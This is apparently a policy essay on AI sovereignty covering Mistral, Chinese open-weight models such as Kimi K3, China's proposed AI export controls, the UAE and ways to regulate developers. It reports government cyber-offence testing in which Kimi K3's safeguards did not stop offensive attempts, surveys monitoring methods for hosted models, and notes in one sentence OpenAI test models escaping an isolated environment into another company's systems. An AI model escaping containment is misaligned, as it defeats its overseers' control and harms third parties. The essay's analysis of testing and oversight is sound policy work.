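The French government has promoted Mistral, the Paris company behind the chatbot Le Chat. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) reports that officials put considerable resources into presenting Mistral and attracting investors at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where President Macron promised to "simplify" EU rules. That November, Macron called for a European preference in public procurement, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Mistral still depends on foreign hardware despite French support, and is building data centres in Europe with the American chip company NVIDIA.

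In late 2023 the French government also tried to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act to help firms like Mistral, but failed, according to GZERO Media. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council told the outlet that France supports AI rules only in ways that help French companies compete.

This looks like the beginning of regulatory capture, since the same government was raising money for a company and arguing for lighter rules on it. But there was also a reasonable dispute about what the law should regulate. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can stay below such a threshold and still get dangerous abilities out of a model, for example by letting it do more computation each time someone uses it. A critic could therefore argue in good faith that the law should concentrate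 on how people use models. Fixed compliance costs also hurt small companies more. A €5 million bill is 10 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of €50 million, but 0.05 percent for one with €10 billion.

Ansari proposes adding controls on running models to address the weakness of training thresholds, while keeping the thresholds as a first filter. A government worried mainly about misuse could have proposed something similar, whereas one that wanted only to protect a champion would have been content with weaker rules. France's failed attempt to change legislation is good evidence of a conflict of interest but weaker evidence of capture, because arguing for a change in legislation is different from a regulator ignoring violations of a law already in force.

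France has power over Mistral's staff, offices and online services. It would have some of this power even if Mistral were foreign-owned, as French police showed when they searched the Paris office of the American company X. France cannot recall the models that Mistral has released openly.

### China's developers before and after release

According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, through the law or by other means. It also has detailed rules for AI services hosted in China, particularly on political content. Anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience online has to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance. Officials can use these powers to find critics as well as fraudsters, so much of this control adds to the risk of misuse by the home state.

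The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* cites a lawyer who has represented Alibaba as saying that, even in China, some influential technology companies had won changes to policies at the draft stage. This does not prove regulatory capture, because consulting them about a rule can improve it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much control a state keeps over a model once a company publishes its weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities. They used a benchmark of 41 software flaws and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

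| Result | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which the model achieved the most serious kind of break-in | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, though it did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

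The more important finding for control is that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the scores do not show whose safeguards work better. But an American developer can strengthen the checks on a model it hosts, as Anthropic did after the June order, whereas Moonshot cannot do that for copies of Kimi K3 on other people's computers.

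Some control remains after a developer publishes a model's weights, but much of it moves to other countries. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence that allows others to run the model. A licence may restrain a large hosting company with a reputation and assets to lose, but it is unlikely to restrain a criminal. Few users own enough hardware to run such a large model, so most will use it through a cloud provider, which can check customers and keep logs. If the provider's servers are in the United States, American authorities may have more power over those users than the Chinese government does.

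### Why Beijing allows it, and the October rules

Chinese officials have reasons to accept this loss of control. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open releases win users abroad and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Publishing the weights also secures China's own supply, because its ministries, banks and armed forces can run models on their own machines without fear of a foreign shutdown. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publication added little danger to China, because most people cannot run the models at scale and the United States already has better ones.

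That reasoning leaves out victims outside China. A gang that uses a Chinese model to steal a small foreign company's data does not threaten China's national security. Webster expects Beijing to restrict releases only when risks it cannot otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. An attack on Chinese systems could lead Beijing to that conclusion, and so could a disaster abroad that people blamed on a Chinese model. Beijing may therefore weigh harm to foreign victims mainly by the damage to China's reputation, much as Israel seems to have done with victims of spyware.

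On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, as EconoTimes reported in *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies had to start registering certain transfers abroad immediately, and the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

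For large models, the draft sets thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations in training, 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable models, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. But open releases would qualify for automatic licences, so a company could release a model almost as soon as it had filed the papers, according to Yuyuan Tantian, in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, so its post is a good guide to the official line. It also reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration within a week.

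Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, as would access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. This makes sense as protection for Chinese technology, because a customer who logs in to a service never receives the model, but it is less convincing as protection against misuse. Officials would approve open releases almost automatically and could do very little afterwards. Registration would at least give them advance notice, and they could still prohibit a release that fell into a banned category. The hard cases will be general models that can write malicious code among many other things.

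CSET reports that Chinese companies also sell complete AI systems that foreign governments run on their own premises. Client governments could misuse these systems, much as they could misuse spyware. The draft would cover overseas deployments that contain restricted technology, so Beijing might be able to veto such a sale, but the client government would have the machines afterwards.

### The United Arab Emirates

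The United Arab Emirates has tried to combine its own models with close ties to Washington. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, produced the open-weight Falcon models and agreed with the United States on a framework for a five-gigawatt computing campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Chatham House sees this as a sensible bargain by a state with capital and energy to offer.

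The policy has improved the Emirates' access to chips and advanced models. It is less clear that it has increased the state's control, because Falcon's weights are public and Washington can still put conditions on the hardware. A foreign supplier imposed the clearest constraint on the Emirati programme, and that constraint concerns China's access to technology more than the treatment of people on whom AI might be used.

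### Regulating from outside

If owning a developer adds so little, a state might do better to regulate its foreign AI suppliers, though Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this approach is failing. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of the AI Act, and a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US government to intervene. Leicht adds that regulating foreign companies works best when politicians are paying little attention, as they were when the EU wrote its data protection law, but they now watch AI closely. Britain's dispute with Apple supports this argument, since pressure from Washington helped limit the British demand to British users.

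Hacker and colleagues are more optimistic about states where businesses deploy AI that others have built. Such businesses have local offices and assets, so a court can enforce a fine without foreign help. Those that obey the rules have a reason to report or sue competitors that do not. They would also like safer models from their suppliers, because they may be liable when something goes wrong.

These views conflict less than they appear to. Leicht is writing mainly about attempts to change how American and Chinese companies develop models, and Hacker and colleagues agree that foreign developers are hard to regulate. They disagree over whether a developer will change its product when a foreign rule becomes expensive. xAI probably lost little by restricting Grok's image tools. A developer would have much more reason to resist a demand to withhold a valuable model from the whole world.

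Once a model's weights are open, local rules may be almost the only control a state has left. A state cannot make Moonshot recall Kimi K3, but it can require a local cloud company to check who rents the machines that run it. These checks work against businesses and careless criminals, but not against a group that rents servers in another country.

A state can learn about foreign AI models by testing them, even if it doesn't own them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. British officials knew about Kimi K3's weak safeguards four days before its weights went online. They had no legal power to delay the upload, but they could warn companies to prepare.

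Leicht argues that such states should spend more on defence against misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise think that a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection today from basic security, such as fixing known flaws in essential systems, than from training a model. Defence also works against the misuse of any model, whoever owns it.

### Conditions for backing a champion

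A government may still want a national developer for jobs, languages or security of supply. If so, it can set conditions, ideally before it provides funding. Each design in the table addresses a problem from an earlier case.

| Design | Earlier failure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety terms written into licences and grants | German end-use promises were not part of the weapons licence | Cannot bind people who have downloaded a model |
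| Golden share | FinFisher reportedly moved work out of reach of export controls | Gives ministers power they may misuse |
| Independent regulator | Greek bodies close to the government found little | Needs expert staff |
| Procurement terms | Britain depended on BAE for ships and aircraft | Cover only what the state buys |
| Audit rights | Italian agencies would not open their logs to Paragon | Some uses are secret |
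| Hosted access instead of open weights | Nobody could recall encryption software from foreign users | Importers depend on the host |
| Joint action by importers | Israel ignored Spain's requests | Members may break ranks |

The most useful licence or grant condition is probably a right to delay the release of weights until independent testers have finished. With such a right, the result on Kimi K3's safeguards could have led to changes before the weights were released. The terms should also cover testing inside the company, because a condition that applies only at release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

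A golden share lets a government veto certain company decisions even if it owns almost none of the stock. With one in DeepMind, Britain could have blocked the sale to Google or attached conditions to it. The list of vetoes should be short. Power to stop the company from moving abroad helps keep it within the state's legal reach, but a minister who could also order changes to safeguards could make the demand that the Pentagon made of Anthropic.

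An independent regulator is more useful if it answers to more than one government. Hacker and colleagues praise the EU for having its central AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. France therefore does not have the main responsibility for policing Mistral under those rules, whereas Britain investigated its own champion, BAE. But the AI Office may be underfunded. Hacker and colleagues put its planned budget at €46.5 million, compared with €116 million for Britain's institute.

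Procurement is the one area where security of supply clearly helps a state control misuse. Chatham House recommends that governments buy AI systems that work with several vendors' products. A ministry that can easily change suppliers can also threaten to drop one that tolerates abuse. Macron's preference for European suppliers could weaken that threat if only one European company can provide what the ministry needs.

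Audit rights have to cover the customer as well as the developer. The Italian agencies objected to showing Paragon their logs, and an inspector who has a security clearance and works for neither the vendor nor the agency would address much of that objection. The contract should give the inspector access from the start, because an agency under suspicion has little reason to agree to it later.

Hosted access keeps the model on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its hosted coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, a few of which the group had already broken into. The developer of a downloaded model might never have known about the attacks. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of running models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use.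 These methods work best when the host cooperates and the users have limited skill. None was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, so hosting does little against misuse by the home state. Monitoring every request also creates a record of what people ask, which a government may want to read.

Hosted access renews importing states' fear of a shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that these states negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. A producing state that accepted such terms could keep control over dangerous models while giving other countries less reason to rely on released weights, which nobody can recall.

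Countries that import AI would have more bargaining power if they acted together. In an earlier example, a company left a country where it earned €5 million a year because compliance would have cost €8 million. If five such countries adopted the same rule, and complying once satisfied all of them, the company would lose €25 million a year by leaving, so it would comply. If three of the five exempted it, the remaining €10 million would still justify compliance, but a fourth exemption would make leaving cheaper again. Common technical standards make such coalitions easier to hold together. Under the AI Act, a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law, so countries that help write the standards can influence developers they could not regulate alone.
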